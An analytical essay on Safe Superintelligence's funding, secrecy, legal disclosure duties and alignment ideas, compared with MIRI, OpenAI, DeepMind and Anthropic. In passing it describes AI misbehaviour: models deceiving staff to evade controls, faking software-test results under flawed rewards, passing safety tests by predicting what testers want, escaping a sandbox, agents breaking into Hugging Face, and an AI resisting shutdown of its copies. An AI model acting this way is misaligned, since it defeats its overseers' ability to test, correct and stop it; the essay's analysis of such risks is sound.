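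Because the institute lived on donations, it was free to change its mind. When Yudkowsky decided that the programming language Flare was the wrong problem to solve, no customers were waiting for it and nobody could sue. The institute could also refuse to sell anything. When Karnofsky asked about patents and commercial products, the staff said that spreading knowledge useful for building AGI might be dangerous and could work directly against their mission.

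Karnofsky thought this was probably a mistake. He argued that if the institute had rare insights, it should be able to turn some of them into harmless products such as speech recognition or translation software. These would bring in money and prestige and make the staff accountable to something other than their own intuitions. He saw few impressive achievements and could not tell whether this was the right team for the job. The staff replied that they had little to show partly because they had changed course so often.

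His argument is a good one against insulation in general, including SSI's. Customers can distract researchers, but they also find out whether something works. SSI does at least have investors who have put billions at risk, and Nvidia saw some of the research before investing. The institute's donors, by contrast, mostly shared its beliefs already.

### What happened to the other laboratories

The history of earlier AI labs gives reason to doubt SSI's insulation from commercial pressure. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with some protection from that pressure but came to depend on commerce.

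DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, a little over three years after starting it, on the condition that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. Google never published the names of the board's members. The founders then spent years trying to negotiate a legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence, but Google ended the talks, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research group, and the combined laboratory now builds the Gemini models for Google's products.

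OpenAI's case shows most clearly how investors can undo a protection. It raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit company with no caps on profits, according to The Fletcher School. That December, OpenAI proposed to free the business from the nonprofit's control, and critics wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to stop it. Under the October 2025 settlement, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board, but its stake fell to about a quarter and the profit caps ended.

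People who had left OpenAI set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests besides its shareholders'. They also gave a trust, whose members own no shares, the power to choose most of the directors. Even so, by April 2025 Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from Google and Amazon, Reuters reported. It was developing its AI on Google's chips, and Amazon had announced that Anthropic would be the first customer for a supercomputer with hundreds of thousands of Amazon's own chips. Two of Anthropic's investors were therefore also its suppliers, and the trust doesn't reduce its need for their chips.

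In all three cases, the cause was that the laboratory needed more compute than its first backers could pay for, and those who could pay wanted something in return. SSI's tenfold expansion looks a lot like the start of the same process. It may even have accepted a condition like the one OpenAI's investors imposed in 2024, but its agreements are private.

The history shows that protections against commercial pressure tend to fail, but it is less conclusive about whether the laboratories became more dangerous when they did. Revenue can also make a company more independent. A laboratory that earns billions from customers can refuse an investor's demands, whereas SSI has to keep its investors happy because it has no other source of money.

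### Why SSI might hold out

SSI's best reply is that its insulation only has to last until it has built a safe superintelligence, so postponing commercial pressure could be enough. SSI has also raised roughly $8 billion without selling anything, which none of the other three had done at the same age. Its lack of a charter may matter less than it seems, since OpenAI's elaborate structure did little to keep OpenAI out of commerce. Sutskever saw this from inside OpenAI, which may be one reason he turned Meta down.

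There is some truth in this, but SSI would have to go without a product for a very long time. DeepMind operated for a little over three years before its sale to Google. OpenAI operated for about as long before it created its for-profit arm in 2019, and Anthropic released its first commercial model about two years after its founding. SSI is two and a half years old. If it succeeds at the earliest date Sutskever has given, it will have gone almost six and a half years without a product, about twice as long as the longest of these periods.

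Commercial pressure on SSI will also grow as its safety decisions become more important. While SSI has only research, its investors have no product to push it to sell. Once it has a system that can learn any job, they will see how their shares might become worth ten times as much, and each month of further safety testing will look expensive. Sutskever would then need to say no again, to people who already own part of the company.

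## Secrecy

SSI reveals very little about its work, so outsiders may not find out if Sutskever gives in to his investors. The public knows who runs the company, roughly how much money it has raised and what it hopes to build. SSI has not described its methods, published any results or explained how it would decide that a system was safe.

### What SSI keeps to itself

SSI discouraged its employees from mentioning the company on their LinkedIn profiles, according to an early 2025 Wall Street Journal report that lennxa quotes in *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year*. Interview candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks radio signals. CTech reported that the Tel Aviv office had no sign outside.

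The LinkedIn rule was either never strict or has loosened. In July 2026, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) counted 33 people who listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn, probably more than half of the staff.

Hiding the names of SSI's staff makes it harder for a company like Meta to hire them, and publishing the names would not help anyone judge whether SSI's research is safe. Rivals would gain the most from learning its methods. Its results would show how close it is to a superintelligence. The public has the most reason to want its safety plans (what it would test for and what would make it stop), and rivals could probably do the least with those.

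### Why a laboratory might keep secrets

One reason for secrecy is to protect a lead. A laboratory with this aim hides its methods and promising results until it has a product or its rivals catch up. Sutskever's remarks mostly fit this motive. When Patel asked how developers could make models learn more as people do, Sutskever answered that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He attributed this to "circumstances" and did not mention any danger in the ideas. His remark to Reuters about open-sourcing was also about what the rest of the industry does.

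A laboratory might instead keep its methods secret because it fears what other people would do with them. It would then have to withhold them from friendly rivals too, perhaps permanently, but it would have good reason to publish anything that made AI safer without making it more capable. SSI's founders did not give this reason for secrecy in their announcement, and Sutskever did not give it to Reuters or Patel.

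Security measures against theft are meant to stop spies or dishonest employees from taking a model's weights and code, and the Faraday cage is presumably one of them. The founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) list "security" among the things their business model protects. But a company can secure its weights and still publish a description of its safety tests, so the risk of theft doesn't explain why SSI has no public safety plan.

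### How the Singularity Institute closed its code

Yudkowsky gave up open-source development in 2000 mainly because he had come to think a seed AI would take fewer resources, so he no longer needed as much help. In his January plan, he had wanted outside programmers for their labour. He argued that each brilliant idea drains resources in a closed project, since the team has to build and test it, but attracts more programmers in an open one. In the note announcing the private team, he did not warn that rivals might copy the code or that it would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

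He did worry about governments. He had earlier wanted to run the final AI across the Internet on many people's computers, but dropped the idea mainly because such a visible project would invite regulation or protest. He wanted supporters to oppose regulation of AI development and to evade it if it passed. He thought a few possible laws could force the project to move to Australia or China, but saw "no need to be more specific" about them. Avoiding regulation is an uncomfortable motive for a project meant to protect humanity, though there is no evidence that SSI shares it.

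Yudkowsky published nearly everything else. He thought that someone would spread the idea of the Singularity anyway, and that opponents would accuse its supporters of plotting the end of humanity whether or not they admitted to it. The institute later published its seed AI design and its theory of Friendly AI, which let people argue with him at the time and let Garfinkel check his forecasts two decades later. SSI's critics have almost nothing comparable to examine.

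The institute, by then called MIRI, became more secretive in November 2018, when it announced that it would keep most results of its newer research private by default, partly because they might help others build dangerous AI. Two years later, its leaders reported that this research had largely failed, which outsiders had not been in a position to tell them sooner.

### The e-mail of January 2016

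Sutskever argued for secrecy on safety grounds long before he founded SSI. The fullest version of his argument is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is blacked out wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. The writer recommended a post called "Should AI Be Open?" on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

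He explained that the post was about a hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. If that happened, and a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an enormous amount of hardware to build the unsafe one. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

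Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) made the e-mail public but left this remark out of the post's main text, although VentureBeat quoted it from the copies OpenAI released. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk, who was suing it, had never expected it to open-source AGI. The shortened quotation supports that point fairly, but the missing words show that OpenAI's early openness was partly a way to attract researchers. Sutskever is one of the post's named authors, so there is little doubt that the e-mail is genuine.

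Others at OpenAI also expected it to become less open. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker, explaining that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology. Musk approved the answer.

The e-mail's argument reasonably supports hiding methods that make AI more capable, at least if a hard takeoff is likely, but it does not justify hiding safety methods. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing methods that make safe AI easier to build should help.

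SSI may find it difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research. Sutskever suggested to Patel that alignment is hard because models learn human values in a fragile way, which might be another case of their poor generalisation. If so, a single discovery could make AI both safer and more capable, and SSI could not publish the safety findings without helping its rivals. This might explain why Sutskever has not released any safety research, though he told Reuters that he hoped to release some. SSI would then have the most reason to hide its most important safety work.

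### A promise that nobody can check

SSI's founders promise that safety will always remain ahead of capabilities, but outsiders cannot see the company's progress on either. SSI would look the same from outside whether its safety research was years ahead or had barely begun, so its silence is little evidence either way. In August 2026, Globes reported that AI experts were not at all certain the company had built a safer model.

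SSI does not appear to have published a safety framework. Other frontier labs publish these to set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In August 2026, 机器之心 described SSI's website as little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

SSI isn't known to have signed any voluntary safety commitment. The best-known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a month before SSI was founded, and others have joined since. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, covered seven companies in its first index of 2025 and eight in its second. Neither index included SSI, which had published almost nothing that could be graded.

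Companies write these frameworks themselves and can weaken them whenever they like, so a framework would not prove that SSI was safe. But outsiders can at least notice when a company changes or breaks a published rule.

### Which laws would make SSI disclose more?

California and the European Union both require AI developers by law to disclose safety information. SSI is an unusual case under both laws because it has a great deal of compute but no revenue and no released model.

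California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SSI could certainly afford such a model. An H100, a common Nvidia chip in 2024, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or around $140 million at $2 an hour. But the threshold applies to each model separately, so a laboratory could spend billions on small experiments without reaching it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold, and SSI might also build a very powerful model without reaching it.

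If SSI started a training run above the threshold, it would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. Investment is not revenue, and Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. But its duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point.

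| Duty | Who has it | Would it bind SSI before a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (California) | Large frontier developers | No |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using models internally (California) | Large frontier developers | No |
| Publish a report on a new model (California) | All frontier developers, when they release it | No |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state (California) | All frontier developers | Yes |
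| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk (California) | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation (California) | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Document the model and publish a summary of its training data (EU) | Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market | No |
| Test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents (EU) | The same companies, if the model poses a systemic risk | No |

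The duty to report incidents would matter most. For example, SSI would normally have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services if a model deceived staff to get around their controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. The public would not see the report, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law. If SSI failed to report, it would be breaking the law but would not face SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large developers.

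The ban on false statements would do little to test SSI's best-known promise, because the founders wrote that they "plan" to keep safety ahead of capabilities, and it is hard to prove that they had no such plan.

Releasing a model in Europe would bring SSI many more duties. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. SSI might therefore have to notify the Commission before a release if it already intended to offer the model in Europe.

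SSI also postpones most of its legal duties to disclose by selling nothing. A revenue threshold for these duties sensibly spares small start-ups from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of the danger from a company that has raised billions of dollars and intends to build a superintelligence before it earns anything.

### What Nvidia saw

Nvidia has probably seen more of SSI's work than most outsiders. According to the companies' joint press release of July 2026, Nvidia entered their partnership after getting "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research". The companies did not explain who had looked at the research, how long they spent on it or whether they ran their own tests.

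Nvidia's engineers know enough about training large models to judge whether SSI's experiments were real, whether its method beat standard ones on a small scale, and whether more chips were likely to help. Nvidia then made a substantial investment, so it presumably liked what it saw, which is better evidence than SSI's reputation alone.

It isn't strong evidence, though, that the method will work on a much larger scale, which the new chips are partly meant to test. It is even weaker evidence about safety. The companies describe SSI's goal as a "robustly aligned" AI, but they do not claim that Nvidia tested any system's alignment. Nvidia also had an interest in selling chips to SSI, and two companies announcing a partnership would be unlikely to mention doubts.

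An outside check can be more useful when the evaluator publishes its conclusions, as METR did with its work at Anthropic. Outsiders learned what METR thought, though they had to take some of it on trust. SSI could invite an evaluator in on similar terms and still keep its methods secret.

### Is there anything SSI could safely publish?

SSI can argue that publishing would speed up its rivals. This is a good reason to keep its methods and some of its results secret. A very detailed safety plan might also reveal what SSI is building. For instance, a long list of tests for a model that keeps learning while in use would strongly suggest that SSI is building such a model.

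But SSI could publish a more general document without helping Google train a better model. It could state who can stop a training run, what evidence SSI would want before letting a model work unsupervised, and whether anyone outside the company would review that evidence.

SSI may also have little to disclose yet. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he had some promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they were right. A company still testing ideas on a small scale may have no system dangerous enough to need safeguards. This was a fair defense of SSI's secrecy at the time, but it became less convincing once Sutskever announced that SSI had research worth scaling up.

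A developer can publish a safety plan before it has a powerful AI. The Singularity Institute had no AI when it published a nearly book-length account of how to make one friendly. Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models, published a safety policy in 2024 for models more capable than those it had. A company can also write safety rules more easily before it has a valuable model that those rules might force it to hold back.

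Sutskever seems to want more exchange between laboratories than SSI's silence allows. He told Patel that SSI was an attempt to be "a voice and a participant", and that AI companies would eventually need a way to talk to each other. He also thought it would help if they had a short list of ideas about what a superintelligence should care about. SSI could publish its own suggestions for that list without revealing how it trains its models.

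## Safety first: what the company means by safe

When Sutskever announced SSI, he said he meant "safe" in the sense of nuclear safety rather than "trust and safety". GZERO Media notes that internet companies usually call their content moderation teams "trust and safety".

He did not spell out what either would require of an AI. Trust and safety is mostly about whether each answer is acceptable. A chatbot should not abuse its users, invent medical advice or help with fraud, but a company that serves millions of people can survive some bad answers and correct them later. Nuclear engineers try to make one very bad event extremely unlikely. American regulators use a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Before starting a reactor, operators have to show that it will shut down safely even if important parts fail. For a superintelligence, the equivalent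 would be strong evidence, before anyone switched it on, that its makers would not lose control of it.

The comparison to nuclear safety sets a high standard, but nobody knows how to apply it to AI. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident because they understand the physics and know how often pumps and valves break. They have no similar theory of neural networks. A misaligned superintelligence might also look for ways around its own safety systems, which a reactor doesn't do.

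GZERO Media objected that Sutskever's view of safety was too narrow, and asked whether a system would still be safe if it was racially biased, made up answers or deceived its users. SSI can reasonably put off the first two problems while it has no users, but not deception, because a model that deceives its makers could hide the failure of every other safeguard. Sutskever's narrow view also becomes less useful once SSI sends its "15-year-old" to train as a doctor, since a biased doctor can do a lot of harm even while people remain in control of it.

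Sutskever has sometimes asked that AI do good as well as avoid disaster. When Reuters asked about releasing an AI as smart as a human, he said the question was whether it was safe and whether it was "a force for good in the world". These are separate requirements, since a machine that refused every request would be safe but would not be a force for good.

### What it would take to stay ahead

The founders of Safe Superintelligence plan to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while safety "always remains ahead". These aims are compatible if safety limits how fast capabilities advance. Similarly, someone driving at night could go as fast as possible while still being able to stop within the range of the headlights, but would need to know both the car's speed and how far the headlights reach.

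Safety and capability have no common unit, so SSI cannot subtract one from the other. It could instead compare the most capable system it could show to be under control with the most capable system it has. If its safeguards would hold against a model that could do a month of research unaided, and its best model could do only a day's, SSI's safety would be comfortably ahead of its capabilities.

Capability is easier to measure than safety, though standard tests quickly become too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%, and near that ceiling the test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. A test of knowledge would also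 be unsuitable for SSI's learner, which would start out knowing little.

The safety side is harder. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these developers, staying "ahead" means having the safeguards ready before a model gains such a capability. But this works only if tests detect the capability in time, and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, has warned that such tests are not on track for the role people expect them to play. A developer can also test its safeguards only against the models it has. It must forecast whether they would hold against a stronger one, so any estimate of safety's lead would have a wide margin of error.

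If safety fell behind, SSI would have to stop making its models more capable until safety caught up. It could also move researchers from capabilities to safety, which should be fairly easy in a company of about 50 people with no launch dates. OpenAI says it made a similar pause in September 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed training environment meant to contain it. SSI's founders have not said what would make them pause or who would decide.

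Sutskever told Reuters in 2024 that working out what counts as safe would take significant research, and that he didn't want to claim "definitive answers just yet". His answer was honest, but until the company works out what safe means, it cannot know that its safety is ahead of its capabilities.

Sutskever said the most important safety work would come after the breakthrough. To keep safety ahead, SSI would then have to slow down just when it had something worth scaling. In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted the opposite order, with the AI's goals settled before it began to grow. Sutskever's order lets researchers experiment on the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, but the danger is that the first version may already be more capable than they expected.

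### Alignment as a problem of generalisation

In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever connected alignment to the problem SSI was already working on, the poor generalisation of current models. His argument is roughly that developers can use examples and rewards to show a model what they want in only a limited number of situations. In every other situation the model has to extend what it has learned, and current models do this unreliably. In his view, this makes a model's ability to learn and pursue human values fragile. People seem to generalise much better, so a model that generalised as well as they do might also keep good values in unfamiliar situations.

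Sutskever's last step was to ask whether the failures were "not all instances of unreliable generalization". He said that nobody could yet say what would happen if generalisation were much better.

The early steps are plausible, but better generalisation would also spread a bad lesson further, so SSI would need to make sure that training teaches the right lessons. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment accidentally rewards a model for faking the result of a software test, a model that generalises poorly may learn to fake only that kind of test, while one that generalises well may learn that graders reward whatever looks finished and apply this to everything it does.

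A model could also correctly predict what people would call right in any situation without adopting those values as its own goals. It would probably still do well in safety tests, because it could predict what the testers wanted to see. Better generalisation could therefore make this kind of failure harder to detect.

In the interview, Sutskever treated learning values and pursuing them as separate problems, and he discussed a puzzle related to the second. He finds it easy to see how evolution made people want food that smells good, since smell is a chemical signal that genes could connect to the brain's reward system. But almost everyone also cares a great deal about their social standing, including people with serious mental and emotional problems. No sense organ detects social standing, so the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. Patel suggested that this might be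 an example of successful alignment, in which an older, simpler part of the brain got a newer, more intelligent part to pursue its aims.

Sutskever considered one explanation, that evolution marked a fixed place in the brain and made people care about whatever happened there. He rejected it because some people lose half their brain in childhood and still develop all the usual regions in the other half. He called the matter a mystery.

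The human case is therefore good evidence that a learning system can acquire high-level values reliably, but it doesn't show how SSI could produce them. Even in humans, the best generalisers known, values can fail outside the conditions that formed them. Hunger, which Sutskever mentioned, guides people badly now that many of them have plenty of food. Some people who generalise well also do terrible things once they have enough power. A superintelligence as trustworthy as an average person would fall well short of nuclear safety.

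If it worked, better generalisation would help most with SSI's learner, because the learner may change after its makers have checked it. Most adults can change jobs, read new books and make new friends without giving up their basic morals, and a learner with similarly robust values could also keep them as it learned. SSI could test for this by letting copies learn for months in simulated jobs, some alongside people who tried to corrupt them, and then repeating the original tests. But this would give it only months of evidence about a system that might keep learning for years.

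### An AI that cares for sentient life

Sutskever also told Patel that companies had been locked into one big idea, self-improving AI. He thought they should build something better that everyone would come to want, an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". Sentient life means every being that can have experiences, such as pain or pleasure.

He thought an AI that cared about all sentient beings might be easier to build than one that cared only about humans. He said the AI will itself be sentient. People understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, because that is the most efficient way, and he thought human empathy for animals comes from this. An AI that worked the same way might care about other sentient beings with little extra effort from its makers, while restricting its concern to humans would take more work.

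Sutskever gave no argument that the AI will be sentient, and scientists have no accepted test for sentience. An AI that isn't sentient might still understand others by comparing them with itself, but those most like it would be other machines that feel nothing.

The step from understanding others to caring about them is also weak. A poker player imagines being in an opponent's position in order to win the opponent's money. Sutskever admitted that one could argue that people have too little empathy for animals. People keep more than 20 billion chickens, many in crowded sheds, and nearly everyone who eats them knows chickens can suffer. People would have little reason to feel safe if a superintelligence had the same kind of empathy for them.

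Patel raised a different objection. Even if the AI did care about all sentient beings, most of them would eventually be AIs. He spoke of trillions and later quadrillions. With 8 billion people, humans would make up about 0.8% of the total if there were a trillion sentient AIs, and about eight in a million if there were a quadrillion. A superintelligence that counted everyone equally would usually favour the AIs when the two groups needed the same land or electricity. Patel doubted that caring about all sentient beings was the right criterion if the goal was for humans to keep some control of the future.

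"It's true," Sutskever replied. "It's possible it's not the best criterion." He still thought the idea had merit and belonged on a short list for companies to consider. He added that limiting the power of the strongest superintelligence would address many of these concerns. Such a limit would reduce the damage from a wrong goal, but it isn't a reason to choose this goal.

A better reply might be that caring about everyone doesn't require giving everyone equal weight. Someone who loves animals can still rescue a child before a dog. But SSI would then have to decide how much more a human counts than a machine and teach the AI to accept that judgment, which brings back much of the difficulty the broader aim was supposed to avoid. An AI that believed its copies were sentient might also object on moral grounds to anyone shutting them down, and the ability to shut them down is one of the most basic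 safeguards.

Later in the interview Sutskever was less specific, saying that the first real superintelligence should care for sentient life, care for people, be democratic, or some combination of these. These goals can conflict. For example, a majority of voters may prefer cheap chicken to better treatment of chickens.

He thought things could go well "for quite some time" if the first several very powerful systems had such values, but he was less sure about the long run. If everyone had an AI that earned their money and argued for their political interests, they might do nothing but approve its reports. The only lasting solution he offered was for people to become part AI through an advanced brain implant, and he said twice that he did not like it.

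### Goals written in advance

*Creating Friendly AI* proposes a very different way for an AI to get its values. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to design a "goal architecture" before the AI became powerful. This part of the AI would hold its aims and determine how it interpreted them. A Friendly AI would have to work out for itself what to do in situations its programmers had never considered, so the architecture would not be a long list of rules.

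He illustrated this with an imaginary planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly AI in charge of the traffic would also want fewer accidents, so it would find out which side is safer and choose that one. The programmers would not have to settle the dispute first, and it would not matter if they had picked the wrong side.

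Yudkowsky wanted the same to be true of deeper mistakes. In his ideal case, the AI would do the right thing even if every programmer had been wrong about what that was. Part of his solution was "external reference semantics", in which the AI would treat what its programmers told it about Friendliness as evidence of what they were trying to describe, rather than as the definition. If a programmer mistyped a goal, the AI could infer that the typo was unintended and help to correct it.

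Yudkowsky also discussed the familiar worry that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis would turn the solar system into computers, killing everyone in the process. He pointed out that everyone who hears this story, including the sceptic who tells it, knows that the AI has behaved badly. He thought that if an AI fully understood how people make such judgements, its designers might not need to compromise.

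That sounds a lot like Sutskever's hope for better generalisation, and on its own it has the same weakness, because an AI can understand a judgement without acting on it. But Yudkowsky's programmers would build the goal system so that the AI acted on its best current understanding of Friendliness, and its behaviour should then improve as it learned more. Developers who train a neural network cannot program this in. They reward good behaviour, hope that good aims develop, and have no reliable way to tell what aims the finished network has.

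The two approaches differ mainly in whether the makers can inspect the AI's goals directly. Yudkowsky's would let them, but it needs a mind built from parts that people understand, and nobody has built a generally intelligent one. Programmers could also make a mistake in the code meant to help the AI find their mistakes. Sutskever works with neural networks, which already exist and which researchers can test in large numbers. But researchers have to infer a network's values from its behaviour, and behaviour is weakest as evidence when the system is capable enough to detect that someone is testing it.

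Yudkowsky also rejected any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such tricks might work for a while, he wrote, but would "fail utterly in the long term". He thought it prudent to assume that people could not restrain a superintelligence by force. That assumption would rule out relying on Sutskever's third idea, a cap on the AI's power.

### A cap on power

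Sutskever wanted a cap because even a sensible goal could turn out badly in a system that was powerful and single-minded enough. He told Patel he wasn't sure how to impose one but mentioned several possibilities. Companies might agree on limits, build narrow systems that are each superhuman in only one field, or avoid the usual kind of agent, which pursues one reward without end. He noted that people tire of one reward and move on to another, and that governments divide power between branches that never stop fighting.

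Yudkowsky's objection applies mainly to restraints on a superintelligence that already exists. Companies that agree not to build anything above a certain level don't have to outwit a machine, but the agreement has to bind every company that could exceed that level, and the companies need some way to measure it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure on 22 November 2026. As Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains, perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen in training. The lower the figure, the better the prediction. In practice OpenAI uses the logarithm, also called the loss:

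log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

Here N is the number of pieces in the text and each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's source code. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, that score is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options.

Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The plan closely resembles SSI's promise to keep safety ahead, but adds a numerical measure of capability and a point at which to stop.

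Kaplan of Anthropic set out serious flaws in this number on 4 December. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. In Kaplan's examples, reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening their models, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. He wants laboratories to also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

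Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the leading ones. At that rate, a year's normal progress would take nearly two years under the cap. Ivanov was unsure whether the estimate would hold for frontier labs' private models, especially if a cap gave the labs a strong reason to improve them in other ways.

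The cap might not constrain SSI at all, because perplexity measures what a model has learned before deployment, and Sutskever's ideal product would do most of its learning afterwards. A system like a superintelligent 15-year-old might be quite bad at predicting OpenAI's source code when first deployed. A useful limit for SSI would have to cover how fast a system learns, and perhaps how many copies can share what they have learned.

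### Have the companies grown more cautious?

Sutskever predicted that visibly powerful AI would make companies more paranoid and bring rivals together on safety. He gave no dates for this, but 2026 is a fair first test. He also expected the companies' alignment strategies to converge.

In June, OpenAI's leaders published *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan more cautious in tone than the company's statements of the previous autumn. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that they called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who pointed out that the agents were still pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. But the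 break-in showed the sort of visible power that Sutskever had in mind.

Amodei called in September for companies to slow down together, and Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. OpenAI's pause came the same month. Pachocki then published OpenAI's perplexity figures, although he said they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days later and offered to work on shared measures. For the sake of safety, fierce rivals had exchanged data they would normally keep secret, which is quite close to what Sutskever predicted.

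The companies have proposed limits more readily than they have accepted them. In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. Leading companies may also like shared limits out of self-interest, since a rule that slows everyone down lets them be careful without losing their lead. Sutskever's prediction was so vague that almost any increase in caution would have counted as evidence for it.

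The laboratories have agreed less on what a superintelligence should care about. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build one than surrender "humanity's control over its own future". Kaplan opposes recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Both positions are closer to Patel's concern for human control than to Sutskever's care for all sentient life. The laboratories have begun to converge on something like Sutskever's cap, though SSI has not publicly indicated that it would accept one.

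## Being first: does another safety-minded builder help?

SSI's founders have said little about why the world needs another company trying to build superintelligence. The usual argument is that someone is going to build it, and whoever does so first will largely decide how things turn out. On this view, careful people should try to build it first, because a careful builder is better than a careless one.

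According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky and others that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He said MIRI did not have to do the work itself, as long as the people doing it were worried enough about safety. Altman had similar reasons for starting OpenAI. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

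### Will someone build it anyway?

One objection to the argument is that nobody will ever build a superintelligence. When SSI launched in 2024, Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, joked that the company was guaranteed to succeed, because a superintelligence that nobody ever achieves is guaranteed to be safe. If he is right, SSI will lose its investors' money and do little other harm. His doubt is less plausible now that Claude, with a mathematician's guidance, has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

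Other critics think people could build a superintelligence but don't have to. *What if we just didn't build AGI* objects that some circles take the arrival of AGI for granted and discuss only when it will come, how disruptive it will be and whether anyone can align it. The objection has some merit, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars and chips that only a few factories can make, which gives governments more ways to stop it than to stop computer viruses. Sutskever told Patel that regulation might keep companies from deploying a human-like learner widely. But he also expected economies to grow faster in countries with friendlier rules, which would tempt the others to relax theirs.

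AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises the standard reply, from the blogger Scott Alexander. He argues that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, and criticism of AI companies would mostly discourage the careful ones, so reckless developers would get there first. This is a good objection to stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that binds everyone.

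*Against Racing to AGI* disputes the idea that powerful countries benefit from racing to build AGI first. It argues that racing would raise catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and make technical safety research less likely to work, and that the winner would gain less than supporters of racing expect. The point about safety research also applies to companies.

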